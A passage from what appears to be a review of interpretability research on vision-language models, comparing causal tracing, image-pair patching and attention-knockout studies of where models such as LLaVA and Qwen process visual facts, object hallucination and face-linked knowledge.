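The method also doesn't distinguish recognition from guessing. Suppose LLaVA ignores the photograph and answers "New York" to any question about a building's city, and this building happens to be there. Changing "this building" to "Taj Mahal" would lower the probability of "New York", and restoring the phrase would raise it again. The trace would look as if the answer depended on the image. Damaging the image would reveal the guess, because LLaVA would still answer "New York".

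Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, did corrupt the image, adding noise to all the image tokens for 100 correctly answered questions per model and adjusting its strength for each model. They used attribution patching, the gradient method that Bhutani and colleagues used to rank visual tokens, to estimate the effects of restoring states instead of restoring them one by one. They scored the effects by KL divergence from the clean prediction.

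The text-only language models had both of the sites that Meng and colleagues found, one early and one late. LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and a related model had only the late site. Their early MLPs showed no comparable effect at the image tokens or at the words of the question. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had both sites, so the early site isn't always missing when the subject is in a picture.

This is the best evidence that the early peak in LLaVA comes from the change of wording, but it isn't decisive. Attribution patching assumes that the score changes linearly as a state moves from corrupted to clean, and strong noise on 576 tokens could break that assumption. Venhoff and colleagues also used different questions. Basu and colleagues point out that they could change LLaVA's answers by editing the early MLPs with a method called MultEdit, but an edit can work at a place where the model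 didn't originally store the fact.

### Replacing the image with another one

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) proposed the visual equivalent of replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Their method, NOTICE, pairs two realistic pictures that differ in one respect with a two-option question. If the pictures show a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass, the options are "puppy" and "goat". The clean run uses the puppy picture and the corrupted run uses the goat picture, with the same question. The researchers then restore module outputs from the clean run at each text position and measure how much the probability of "puppy" rises.

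They found their pairs in three existing datasets. One labels each picture with a subject, a verb and an object, another covers objects in different states (such as modern and ancient buildings), and the third contains faces with different expressions. They also ran a version that keeps the image the same and changes the text, replacing both options with wrong ones from another question. For each dataset, they used 500 questions that the model answered correctly, and the right option came first in half of them.

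Golovanevsky and colleagues tested BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, so their BLIP results can be compared with those of Palit and colleagues. Golovanevsky's team also repeated the noise experiment on their own questions, which removes the difference in tasks. In BLIP, only the last MLP layers had a large effect with noise, while the middle layers stood out with image pairs. Changing the text instead of the image highlighted early to middle layers. The team reports the same contrast between noise and image pairs for LLaVA.

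The concentration in BLIP's last layers is therefore at least partly a product of the noise. It can't result only from later layers attending to the corrupted image again, because they also attended to the wrong image again in the experiment with image pairs, and the middle layers still had an effect. Noise that multiplies the image vectors by a large number, unlike a second natural photograph, may make the later cross-attention outputs so large that they outweigh any restored state.

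Golovanevsky and colleagues favour image pairs partly because the middle layers stand out, as they do in text-only models. This argument is partly circular, because the experiment is supposed to test whether vision-language models work like text-only ones. Their comparison with generated pictures is more convincing. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to replace one element of a photograph, and these pairs gave very similar maps to the pairs of real photographs, though the generator sometimes introduced other changes, such as extra fingers.

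In LLaVA's early layers, the position that mattered was the correct option in the question, and in later layers it was "Assistant:", the marker at the end of the prompt. When the researchers tested single attention heads, the largest average effect on the logit difference at the word for the correct option was 0.016, while some heads at "Assistant:" had an effect of 0.4. The large effect at "Assistant:" is unsurprising, like the late site in GPT-2 XL.

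The researchers also looked for heads that had large effects in all three datasets, and compared what these heads attended to. In BLIP, a cross-attention head in layer 3 connected words with the patches that showed the corresponding object, and it mattered whether they had changed the image or the text. In LLaVA, none of the consistently important heads did this, and they mainly reduced attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise receive much of it. The researchers measured the heads' effects through interventions but inferred their functions from attention maps, which are weaker evidence.

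### What an image pair leaves uncontrolled

Two photographs of different animals also differ in lighting, background and pose. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that these differences matter little because image encoders are robust to them. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' results partly support this. Their original image editor had slightly altered pixels outside the intended region, so they built a second version of the image pairs in which those pixels were identical. With both versions, the last position came to carry the answer at the same layer. With pairs of photographs from another dataset, which weren't edits of each other, this happened within one layer of that. Stray differences don't seem to affect this late stage, though they could still change which visual tokens look important.

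A more serious limitation for locating knowledge is that NOTICE names both possible answers in the question. The model has to recognise a puppy and choose the word "puppy", but doesn't have to recall anything about puppies. Studying stored facts in the same way would require pictures of two landmarks in different cities and a question that names neither city. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) comes closer to this by copying the visual tokens' states from a picture of one entity into a run with another, although that experiment tests which entity the model identifies.

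Selecting only correct answers also narrows the sample. BLIP correctly answered just 16% of the questions about subjects, verbs and objects, partly because the researchers required an exact match, including capitalization. The traces for that dataset cover only the questions BLIP answered correctly.

Degrading a photograph avoids the need for a second one and keeps the background the same. Bhutani and colleagues compared blur, pixel noise and low light, at strengths chosen to lower accuracy by about 15 percentage points. They located the layer after which restoring all the visual tokens recovers less than half as many answers as restoring them at the start. On one set of questions, the position of this layer varied by at most 1.44 layers across the three kinds of damage in every model. The effects of single tokens inside the vision encoder varied more with the kind of damage. Kumar S and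 colleagues found that the strongest token in a Qwen model had an average effect of 0.54 when they corrupted images with diffusion noise and 0.80 when they blurred them.

The table sets out the choices behind the three adaptations.

| Study and models | What the experimenter corrupts | What stays the same | What the experimenter restores | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palit and colleagues: BLIP | All 577 image vectors, by multiplying them by noise | The question | One hidden state in the question encoder or answer decoder | Recovery rate of the right answer's probability |
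| Basu and colleagues: LLaVA, multimodal Phi-2 | The words that refer to the image | The image and the states of all visual tokens | MLP or attention outputs at one position, in one layer or a window | Gain in the right answer's probability |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues: BLIP, LLaVA-1.5-7B | The image, by using a similar one, or the two options in the text | Whichever of the two they don't corrupt | MLP or attention outputs at one text position, or a single attention head | Gain in the right answer's probability; for heads, gain in the logit difference |

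## Where does causal tracing place visual knowledge?

Most of the tracing studies from late 2025 and 2026 tested models on what a picture shows rather than on facts about it, so their results are better evidence about perception than about stored knowledge.

### Objects that are in the picture

In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat about objects in 500 photographs, with questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" They added noise to the whole image, then restored the attention output, the MLP output or the complete hidden state at one layer and one group of positions at a time. For each restoration, they calculated the recovery rate for the probability of "yes".

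Three of the seven groups contained visual tokens: those before the object in the sequence, those on it, and those after it. The other four were the text nearest the image, the word for the object, the later part of the question, and the last position.

Both models have 32 layers. Restoring the hidden states of visual tokens worked best in layers 0 to 10, and restoring the hidden state at the last position worked best in layers 18 to 31. Both results are largely expected, because the early layers are close to the input and the late layers are close to the output.

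The results for separate modules give more detail about what happens in between. Attention outputs had their strongest effect at the last position in the middle layers. Around layer 15, the last position also began to attend much more to the object's visual tokens and to the word for the object. The MLP effects moved from the object's visual tokens in early layers to the word for the object in middle layers, and then to the last position in late layers.

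The researchers describe these stages as the storage and transfer of object representations, but the experiment doesn't test storage in the weights. Also, because the right answer was always "yes", a component that makes "yes" more likely whatever the picture shows could have a high recovery rate. Questions about absent objects would help to distinguish such components from ones that carry information about the object.

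The researchers did use such questions to test a way to reduce object hallucination, in which a vision-language model reports objects that aren't in the picture. They took the attention outputs at the last position from the three layers with the highest recovery rates, weighted them by recovery rate, and added them to the outputs of later layers. They did the same for MLPs and rescaled the results to their original length. The method requires no training.

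The method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 79.0% to 85.2% on the hardest version of POPE, a test that asks whether objects are present. Accuracy was only 78.5% when the researchers confined the method to the first ten layers, and 80.4% when they confined it to the last ten, so the middle layers matter, as the tracing suggested. The exact recovery rates matter much less than the choice of layers, since accuracy was still 84.4% without the weighting. Newer models gained less on POPE, about half a point for Qwen2-VL-7B and one point for InternVL2-8B.

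### Objects that aren't there

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* describes a search for the model components behind these hallucinations. The researchers studied Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and two sizes of InternVL3, using 1,000 POPE questions per model. They added noise to all the visual tokens, restored one attention or MLP module at a time, and measured the logit difference.

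They then compared each module's effect when the model correctly said "no" with its effect when the model wrongly said "yes". They assigned modules with a larger effect on correct answers to a "grounding pathway" and those with a larger effect on wrong answers to a "hallucination pathway". Between 26 and 48 modules per model showed a clear enough difference to be assigned to a pathway.

The researchers conclude that grounding modules concentrate in the middle and late layers, and hallucination modules in the early layers and at both ends of the network. The strongest modules don't fit this pattern well. The percentages in the table show how far up the network each of these modules is.

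| Model | Strongest grounding module | Strongest hallucination module |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MLP, 0% | Attention, 97% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | MLP, 65% | MLP, 23% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Attention, 8% | MLP, 41% |
| InternVL3-8B | MLP, 81% | MLP, 100% |
| InternVL3-14B | MLP, 74% | Attention, 4% |

Tests comparing pairs of models found no significant difference in the overall pattern, but each model has so few modules that the tests could easily miss one. Layer by layer, the models' results were only weakly correlated, with correlations between −0.33 and 0.24.

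Unlike the previous map, this one excludes from both pathways any module that matters equally for right and wrong answers, however large its effect. Every correct answer was "no" and every wrong one was "yes", so the pathways might partly separate modules that favour "no" from modules that favour "yes".

The researchers' own intervention suggests that this is a real problem. They multiplied the outputs of hallucination modules by 0.25 or 0.5, using only the ten strongest modules in LLaVA. The models then invented 40–76% fewer objects, and accuracy fell by at most two points. But if accuracy doesn't rise when a model invents fewer objects, it must be missing more of the objects that are there. If half the questions concern objects in the picture, as in the smaller set on which the researchers chose their settings, we can calculate how many:

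missed objects = 2 × (100% − accuracy) − invented objects

| Model | Accuracy | Invented objects | Missed objects (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.2% → 87.2% | 8.4% → 4.0% | 15.2% → 21.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 88.5% → 88.5% | 5.0% → 3.0% | 18.0% → 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 84.8% → 84.6% | 18.4% → 4.4% | 12.0% → 26.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 88.4% → 86.4% | 15.6% → 5.6% | 7.6% → 21.6% |
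| InternVL3-14B | 88.0% → 87.8% | 15.5% → 9.0% | 8.5% → 15.4% |

With the intervention, Llama invented far fewer objects but missed more than twice as many. It seems mainly to make the models answer "no" more often. The choice of modules still matters, since weakening random ones slightly increased hallucination in the three models tested.

As a check, the researchers switched off the grounding pathway completely, whereas they had only weakened the hallucination pathway. Accuracy fell to chance in every model. When they halved the outputs of the grounding modules instead, accuracy barely changed, and InternVL3-14B hallucinated fewer objects (8% instead of 20%, on a small set of questions). The two pathways may therefore be less distinct than their names suggest.

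The researchers also found that 61–83% of the grounding modules' individual effects favoured the right answer on correctly answered questions, compared with 21–33% on wrongly answered ones. They suggest that, in the latter case, these modules have become aligned with the hallucinated answer. However, when the model answers wrongly, its clean run favours the wrong answer, so restoring any module that helps to carry the model's decision would push it towards that answer.

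### A face and a name

Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, studied questions that require stored facts. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on photographs and profiles of invented people, so they knew which facts it had learned. They then asked for the same fact in two ways, with a photograph ("Where does this person live?") or with a name ("Where does Jane Doe live?").

They corrupted the first kind of prompt by replacing the photograph with one of another person, and the second kind by replacing the name. They restored hidden states, attention outputs or MLP outputs for a whole group of positions at once, such as all the visual tokens. Because an answer can contain several tokens, they scored it by the sum of its tokens' log probabilities and measured how much that sum rose from the corrupted run.

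With names, the MLPs had their largest effect in layers 0 to 5, at the name's positions. With faces, their largest effect was in layers 7 to 12, at the visual tokens. In both cases, attention mattered most at the last position in the middle to late layers. Ko and colleagues suggest that a name can have an early effect through its written form, whereas the model must first combine information from many visual tokens to identify a face.

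The comparison is well controlled because the model, the facts, the type of corruption and the scoring method all stay the same. It is good evidence that a visual cue can take effect several layers later than a written one.

### Stored there or only passing through?

To test whether layers 7 to 12 store where the person lives or only pass it on, Ko and colleagues copied weights from the fine-tuned model into the original LLaVA, which had not been trained on the invented people. They started with the lowest layer and added one layer at a time.

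Copying all the MLP weights produced 79% of the improvement from copying both MLP and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights produced 58%. These add up to more than 100%, so the contributions overlap. The MLPs in layers 8 to 15 contributed the most, which partly matches the layers that tracing had identified for faces.

This is stronger evidence of storage than tracing alone, but it has two weaknesses. Fine-tuning also teaches a model how the answers are phrased, so the copied weights could raise the score of "This person lives in Munich" by making the first four words more likely. Comparing the scores for the right city and another person's city would remove this effect. Each layer's contribution also depends on the order of copying, because all the layers below it already have their new weights when it is copied.

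The result also applies only to facts that the model learned in a short round of fine-tuning. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may be sharper for their invented people than for real people, whom a model learns about from many different sources.

### Making a model forget a person

Ko and colleagues wanted to locate these facts to remove them, for instance when someone asks for their personal data to be deleted. Removing facts from a trained model is called unlearning. Their method trains only the quarter of MLP layers with the largest traced effects for faces, leaving out layers 0 and 1. It lowers the probability of the correct facts about a person and trains the model to keep giving its earlier answers about the hair, clothing and background in the same photographs.

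The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave correct facts after different kinds of training. The first number should fall and the second should stay high.

| What the researchers trained | People to forget | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| The whole language model | 60.0% | 73.5% |
| MLPs with the largest traced effects | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| MLPs with middling effects | 66.0% | 72.3% |
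| MLPs with the smallest effects | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Random MLPs | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention in the layers around its traced peak | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| MLPs with the largest effects, plus answers about appearance | 36.0% | 74.9% |

On both measures, the layers with the largest effects gave better results than those with middling effects. Attention also had a strong peak in the traces, but training it removed few facts, so a peak alone isn't enough to identify a good place to intervene.

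The other two comparisons are harder to interpret. Training random MLPs destroyed the model's ability to answer, even though a random set would normally include some of the useful layers. This might be because the random set included layers 0 and 1, which the researchers had excluded from their own selection. They ran each experiment only once.

The advantage over other methods varied as well. On LLaVA, correct answers about the people to forget fell from 72% to 46%, while those about other people fell from 71.1% to 63.5%. A method that could train on data about the other people did slightly better on both, with 44% and 66.5%. With twice as many people to forget, Qwen2.5-VL still gave correct facts about them 73% of the time, down from 89%.

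Another experiment supports the separation between faces and names. Ko and colleagues first trained LLaVA's name layers to forget people when asked by name, and then trained its face layers to forget them when shown a photograph. Correct answers to photograph questions about these people fell from 72% to 38%, while correct answers to name questions about other people fell only from 36% to 34%. When both steps trained the whole language model instead, correct answers to the photograph questions fell only to 64%, but correct answers to name questions about other people fell from 36% to 18%.

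### Inside the vision encoder

Kumar S and colleagues found a weak correlation in CLIP between a patch's effect and its overlap with the object in question, and it rose only slightly in the later layers. In six larger vision-language models, the correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.09, whether the researchers corrupted the image with blur or diffusion noise.

The object's location does matter. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) replaced visual tokens with an average token just before they entered the language model. Replacing the tokens that covered an object, about 8% of the total, reduced how often LLaVA-1.5-7B named the object from 58% to 19% of cases. Replacing the same number of random tokens reduced it only to 57%.

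The two results are compatible. Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed all of an object's tokens at once, while Kumar S and colleagues tested whether restoring a single state could recover part of a score. A few states elsewhere in the picture could have a large effect when restored, even if the model normally relies on the object's own tokens.

Kumar S and colleagues also designed a task in which several strings cross and a model has to say where one of them ends. They drew the same strings twice, once all in one colour and once with a different colour for each string. In initial trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro could follow the strings when their colours differed but confused them when they were the same colour, even when there were only two.

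They suspect that the encoder doesn't fully preserve how distant parts of a string connect. The task can't confirm this, because the language model might receive the information and fail to use it. They didn't trace any internal states here, and they give no accuracy figures. In an open model, one could test the idea by restoring the encoder's output and later states separately.

### Why the depths differ

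Some of the differences between studies come from comparing different models. But the results vary widely even among LLaVA models with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers:

| Study | Question | Corruption | Where MLPs matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | A fact about something in the picture | Different words | Layers 1–4, at the words that refer to the image |
| Ko and colleagues | A fact about an invented person | Another person's face | Layers 7–12, at the visual tokens |
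| *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* | Whether an object is present | Noise on visual tokens | Layers 17–20, for the three strongest grounding modules |
| Venhoff and colleagues | A fact about something in the picture | Noise on visual tokens | Middle to late layers, at the last position |

The first row differs from the others mainly because Basu and colleagues never corrupted the image. The third row measures the difference between right and wrong answers, not the total effect of a layer.

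The second and fourth rows are harder to reconcile. Both studies used LLaVA-1.5-7B, damaged the visual input and asked for stored facts, yet only Ko and colleagues found important MLPs at the visual tokens. Strong noise and the gradient estimate that Venhoff and colleagues used could have hidden such an effect. Training could also explain the difference. Ko and colleagues had taught the model facts together with the faces, so it could learn to link a face directly to a city. For a famous building, LLaVA probably learned most of the facts from text and has to connect them to the picture. Tracing both kinds of fact with swapped images in the same model would show which explanation is right.

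Other comparisons apply the same method to different models. The MLPs that Ko and colleagues selected as most important for faces are in layers 7 to 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but are scattered between layers 8 and 22 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that the attention heads that matter for naming and locating objects lie in the early to middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and the middle to late layers of InternVL-3.5.

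Where a trace places visual knowledge also depends on the task. Within each model they studied, Schaumlöffel and colleagues found largely different heads for naming an object and for drawing a box around it. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared drawing a box with judging how two objects relate, such as which is on the left. Replacing the visual tokens covering one object reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success at locating it from 85% to 20%, but reduced its accuracy on the relation only from 96% to 95%. Object positions were also readable in earlier layers than the relation. A trace of one task can therefore miss information that the model needs for another, even with the same picture.

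### Recognising and recalling

Venhoff and colleagues treat recognising the entity in a picture and recalling a fact about it as separate steps. To measure the second step, they asked each model to identify the entity and kept only the questions where it succeeded. They then compared its answers with those of its underlying language model, which received the entity's name as text.

Eleven of 14 vision-language models did worse than their text-only counterparts. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% for the text model, while Gemma-3-12B scored 40% in both forms. So a model can recognise something and still fail to recall stored facts about it.

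Venhoff and colleagues argue that LLaVA recognises the entity too late for the early MLPs to retrieve the fact. Using probes at the question's token positions, they could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle to late layers in LLaVA, but from the first layers in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

They also tested the idea by intervention, using questions that LLaVA models answered wrongly but their text models answered correctly. When they copied the text model's early MLP outputs for the entity's name into the vision-language model, it answered 35% of these questions correctly, compared with 16% for randomly chosen positions. The later layers can therefore use the facts if they receive them. However, the copied outputs may already contain the answer, so the test can't show that late recognition caused the original failure.

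The face trace doesn't separate recognising the face from recalling the city. Swapping the photograph changes both the person and their city, so the peak in layers 7 to 12 could come from either step or both. The weight-copying experiment has the same problem, because the original LLaVA had learned neither the faces nor the facts.

One way to isolate the second step is to keep the image the same. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), researchers showed a model a picture of an object in an altered colour, such as a blue strawberry. They used one prompt for the colour in the picture and another for the object's usual colour, then copied internal values between the two runs. Any difference between the runs could come from the wording of the prompt, but not from the picture.

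### Where the traces agree

The most consistent result is that attention at the last position has a strong effect, in the middle layers when the question is whether an object is present and in the middle to late layers when the question is about a face or a name. Venhoff and colleagues also found this late site in all five of their vision-language models. Text-only models have it too, so this part of the process doesn't seem specific to images.

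There is also good evidence that the visual tokens keep information the model needs until partway through the language model. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) ran models on a picture of a blue banana and replaced hidden states with those from a picture of a yellow one. Replacing the states at every position changed 60–84% of the answers, while replacing only those at the text positions changed 0–2%.

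The evidence about MLPs is less consistent. They matter at the object's visual tokens in the first study, and at the visual tokens for faces in all three models that Ko and colleagues traced. But the LLaVA models that Venhoff and colleagues studied lacked the early MLP effects seen in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Whether a vision-language model retrieves a fact at the visual tokens may therefore depend on how it learned to connect images with its existing knowledge.

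## By what route does image information reach the answer?

In a model like LLaVA, the last position can get information about a picture directly from the visual tokens (the direct route) or from the question tokens, once they have attended to the visual tokens (the text-mediated route). An experimenter can compare the routes by using attention knockout to block one and leave the other open.

Zhang and colleagues studied four LLaVA models and concluded that the answer depends mainly on the text-mediated route. Other researchers asked different kinds of questions and found a clear direct route in some of the same models.

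### Blocking one route at a time

Zhang and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B and Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8B. All four use the same image encoder, but the last two encode the picture in several sections at higher resolution, so their number of visual tokens varies. The questions come from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs that also records the objects' locations. The researchers used six types of question, with an average of about 920 per type.

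| Question type | Example | Answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | Wood | 1,000 |
| Choose a category | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | Bed | 1,000 |
| Choose a relation | Is the door to the right or the left of the bed? | Right | 964 |
| Compare | What is common to the bike and the dog? | Color | 570 |
| Logic | Are there either women or men that are running? | No | 991 |
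| Position | In which part of the image is the dog? | Left | 1,000 |

They chose question types on which LLaVA-1.5-13B was more than 80% accurate and sampled questions that it answered correctly. For each model, they then left out the questions it got wrong. Some of the remaining answers may still be lucky guesses. The probability of a guessed answer shouldn't fall when the model loses access to the picture, so these guesses make the image look less important than it is.

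In the knockout mask, each row is a position that attends, and each column is a position it can attend to. Zhang and colleagues' knockout formula swaps the two indices relative to their causal mask formula. Taken literally, the knockout formula would stop the visual tokens from attending to the question, which the causal mask already prevents. Their results make sense only if the rows are the attending positions.

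They blocked nine layers at a time and recorded the relative change in the probability of the answer's first token. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers:

| Blocked connection | Relative change | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Last position reading the question | Up to about −30% (attribute questions) | Middle layers |
| Last position reading the image | Almost none, except a slight fall on position questions | – |
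| Last position reading itself | Almost none | – |
| Question reading the image | About −60%, averaged over all six types | Layers 0–4 |
| Question reading the image | About −21%, averaged over four types | Around layer 10 |

The comparison and logic questions had only a small fall around layer 10. For all six question types, the order of the layers fits the text-mediated route, since information moves from the image to the question in the lower layers and from the question to the last position in the middle ones.

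The 60% fall is surprisingly large. If the model received no information about the door but still chose between "wood" and "metal", the right answer should keep a probability of about 50% on average, so the relative change should be no worse than about −50%. Blocking hundreds of visual tokens in the first layers may therefore also disrupt how the model processes the question, for example by increasing its attention to the remaining tokens.

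The near-zero result for the direct route also needs careful interpretation because each test blocked only nine layers. The last position could read the image in other layers, or other pathways could compensate, as *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests. Zhang and colleagues ran a stronger test of the upper layers by removing the visual tokens from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B. Accuracy on the six question types stayed the same, so no position needs to read the image in those layers to answer these questions.

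Most of these questions are about what the picture shows rather than stored facts, but Zhang and colleagues found the same sequence on OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. They also gave the text-only language model behind LLaVA-1.5-13B detailed captions in place of the picture. In that test, information passed directly from the captions to the last position in the lower layers. The weak direct route in LLaVA therefore isn't a general feature of how the language model processes material that comes before a question.

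### The whole picture, then the object

To find out why image information reaches the question tokens at two different depths, Zhang and colleagues divided the visual tokens into those that overlap an object mentioned in the question and all the others, then blocked attention from the question to each group separately. Blocking the other tokens caused most of the early fall in the answer's probability, while blocking the object's tokens caused most of the fall around layer 10. They conclude that general information about the whole picture reaches the question tokens first, and details of the mentioned objects reach them in later layers.

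The evidence for the later stage is stronger. Patches outside the object usually outnumber those on it, and blocking more tokens may do more damage whatever they contain, so the early fall in probability could partly reflect how many patches were blocked. Blocking an equal number of random patches would test this. The number of patches can't explain the later fall if blocking the smaller group has the larger effect. The patches outside the object also contain more than background, because the image encoder spreads information about an object across the picture.

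Another possible explanation for the early stage is that a few patches hold a summary of the whole image. Earlier research had found such summaries in patches with unusually long vectors. Zhang and colleagues excluded these patches, an average of 3.3 out of 576 per image, and still found the same two stages.

They also varied the window from one layer to 15 on the attribute questions. Two falls in probability appeared in the lower layers at every size, although they grew larger and gradually merged as the window widened. The nine-layer window therefore doesn't create the two stages, but it does blur their location, because a window centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14.

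The two stages are less distinct in some of the other models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the early fall was much smaller. Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8B had only one visible fall when the researchers blocked the whole image. When they blocked the object's patches and the other patches separately, the other patches still mattered more in the lower layers, and the object's patches mattered more in the next layers.

Further tests on LLaVA-1.5-13B show which words the information passes through. For "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", around layer 10, much of the image information goes to the right option, "wood", and hardly any goes to "metal". Information from the options later flows to the last position. Blocking this flow from the right option makes the answer less likely, while blocking it from the wrong option makes the answer more likely.

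In the relation questions, blocking the correct option had little effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that the options come in the middle of these questions. In "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", the word "right" can't attend to "bed", which comes later, so it can't collect all the information needed to answer. Most of the image information goes to other words. The text-mediated route thus depends on the question's wording as well as the model.

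### When the question doesn't contain the answer

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues found a direct route in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models Zhang and colleagues studied. They wrote 100 questions about objects in photographs, such as "What is on the bed?", and started the model's reply with "It is a", so that the next token should name the object.

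They then blocked the last position from reading either the object's visual tokens and their immediate neighbours, or all the other visual tokens. Their score is the share of the original performance that remains, so 1.00 means blocking had no effect and 0 means every answer became wrong.

| Tokens the last position can't read | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
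| The object and its neighbours | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All other visual tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The last position reads the object most in the middle to late layers. But the model keeps two thirds of its performance even when the last position can't read the object in any layer, so the remaining information must come through other positions. These could be the words of the question, the "It is" of the reply or other visual tokens. With only 100 questions, small differences between columns could be due to chance.

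The results don't necessarily conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues. Half of their question types name the possible answers, so the model can gather evidence for an answer at the word in the question that names it. "What is on the bed?" doesn't name any possible answers. Neither do the position questions, the one GQA type with a slight direct effect. The studies also use different scores. Zhang and colleagues measure the fall in an answer's probability, which can happen without changing the answer, while Neo and colleagues' score falls when answers become wrong.

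They also tested Basu and colleagues' suggestion that the visual tokens along the bottom edge of the picture summarise the image. They blocked these tokens from attending to any other visual tokens, in every layer, and performance stayed at 1.00. So for these questions, the language model doesn't need to build a summary in those tokens. The tokens could still hold a summary from the image encoder, which this test doesn't affect.

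### From pictures to video

In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) tested the role of the answer options more directly in models that take video. They fine-tuned the image model LLaVA-NeXT-7B on video questions. The resulting model receives eight frames of 144 visual tokens each. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about events and movement, kept only the questions it answered correctly, and used the same score and nine-layer windows as Zhang and colleagues.

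With video, one can also block the connection between frames. Stopping visual tokens from attending to earlier frames in the first half of the layers reduced accuracy on these questions by between 18% and 61%, depending on the task. Doing the same in the second half reduced it by at most 1.7%. On most tasks, the original image model was not similarly sensitive to blocking in particular layers, so the model seems to have learned to combine frames in its early layers through training on video.

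After that, the route resembles the one in LLaVA-1.5. Information moves from the video to the question in the early to middle layers, and from the question to the last position in the middle to late layers. Most of what reaches the last position comes from the correct option. On some tasks, that option receives information directly from the video, while on others, such as counting moving objects, it receives it through the rest of the question.

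Kim and colleagues then removed the options and asked the model to complete a sentence, such as "The gray cube moves to the". Without the options, information also moved directly from the video to the last position, in the middle layers. They used the same fine-tuned model and some of the same tasks, so this difference is good evidence that listing the options strengthens the text-mediated route. It also supports the explanation for the difference between LLaVA's results on GQA and on naming objects.

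Knockout alone shows only that blocking a connection does damage. To test whether the connections they had identified were enough, the researchers kept those and blocked the rest, which made up 58% of all connections and included every direct connection from the video to the last position. Accuracy on TVBench, the source of their multiple-choice questions, fell only from 51.5% to 51.2%. Blocking the same number of random connections reduced it to 40.1%. On another test, TOMATO, accuracy fell by one point when they kept only the selected connections and by seven when they blocked random ones.

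This is stronger evidence than tests of separate windows, because all the blocks apply at once. The researchers chose the layers from a single TVBench task, so the small loss on TOMATO is particularly useful evidence. They didn't report the same test without answer options, where the direct route would presumably matter more.

### Scoring an answer of many words

All these experiments track a single token, which works for a short answer such as "wood". Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns whether they tracked the first or the last token of an answer. But in a caption that begins "The image depicts", the first few words would be much the same for any picture, so their probabilities are weak evidence of what information the model has taken from the image.

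One could instead track the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But the product of many small changes is a huge one. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, give the example of an answer with 125 tokens, the average length in one of their datasets. If a knockout lowers the probability of every token by 5%, the relative change for the whole answer is:

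100 × (0.95¹²⁵ − 1) = −99.84%

At that length, almost any intervention scores close to −100%, and the differences between layers disappear. To avoid this, they take a root that depends on the number of tokens, L. If p is the probability of the whole answer in the intact run and p̂ its probability after the knockout, the score is:

relative change = 100 × (p̂^(1/L) − p^(1/L)) / p^(1/L)

The root turns the product into the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In the example, the score becomes −5%. For an answer with one token, the formula is the same as the original. When the researchers compared the two versions on Llama 3.2-Vision, the patterns for short answers appeared with both, but those for captions and long chains of reasoning appeared only with the root.

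This average can hide a large effect on one important word. Suppose the answer again has 125 tokens, and a knockout lowers the probability of "toucan" by 99% but leaves the other probabilities unchanged. The score is only −3.6%, a smaller change than if every token's probability fell by 5%. Long answers also contain many words that hardly depend on the picture, so they tend to score closer to zero than short ones.

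Saporita and colleagues therefore also scored words separately. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, blocking image information from reaching the text lowered the probability of "near" by 55% and that of "of" by only 2%. They conclude that words for spatial and other relations depend most on the image, while articles and prepositions such as "of" depend mainly on the surrounding text.

The ranking doesn't entirely support this. "That" fell the most (82%), and "while" was also near the top, but "food" fell by just 1%. As Saporita and colleagues explain, "food" usually follows "a plate of" or "a bowl of", so the model can predict it from those words. Those words, however, would have been unlikely without the picture. A word's score measures how much its prediction depends on the image given the previous words, not how much of the picture it describes. Words such as "that" and "while" may fall so far because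 the sentence could continue in many other ways at that point.

Other researchers have dealt with long answers differently:

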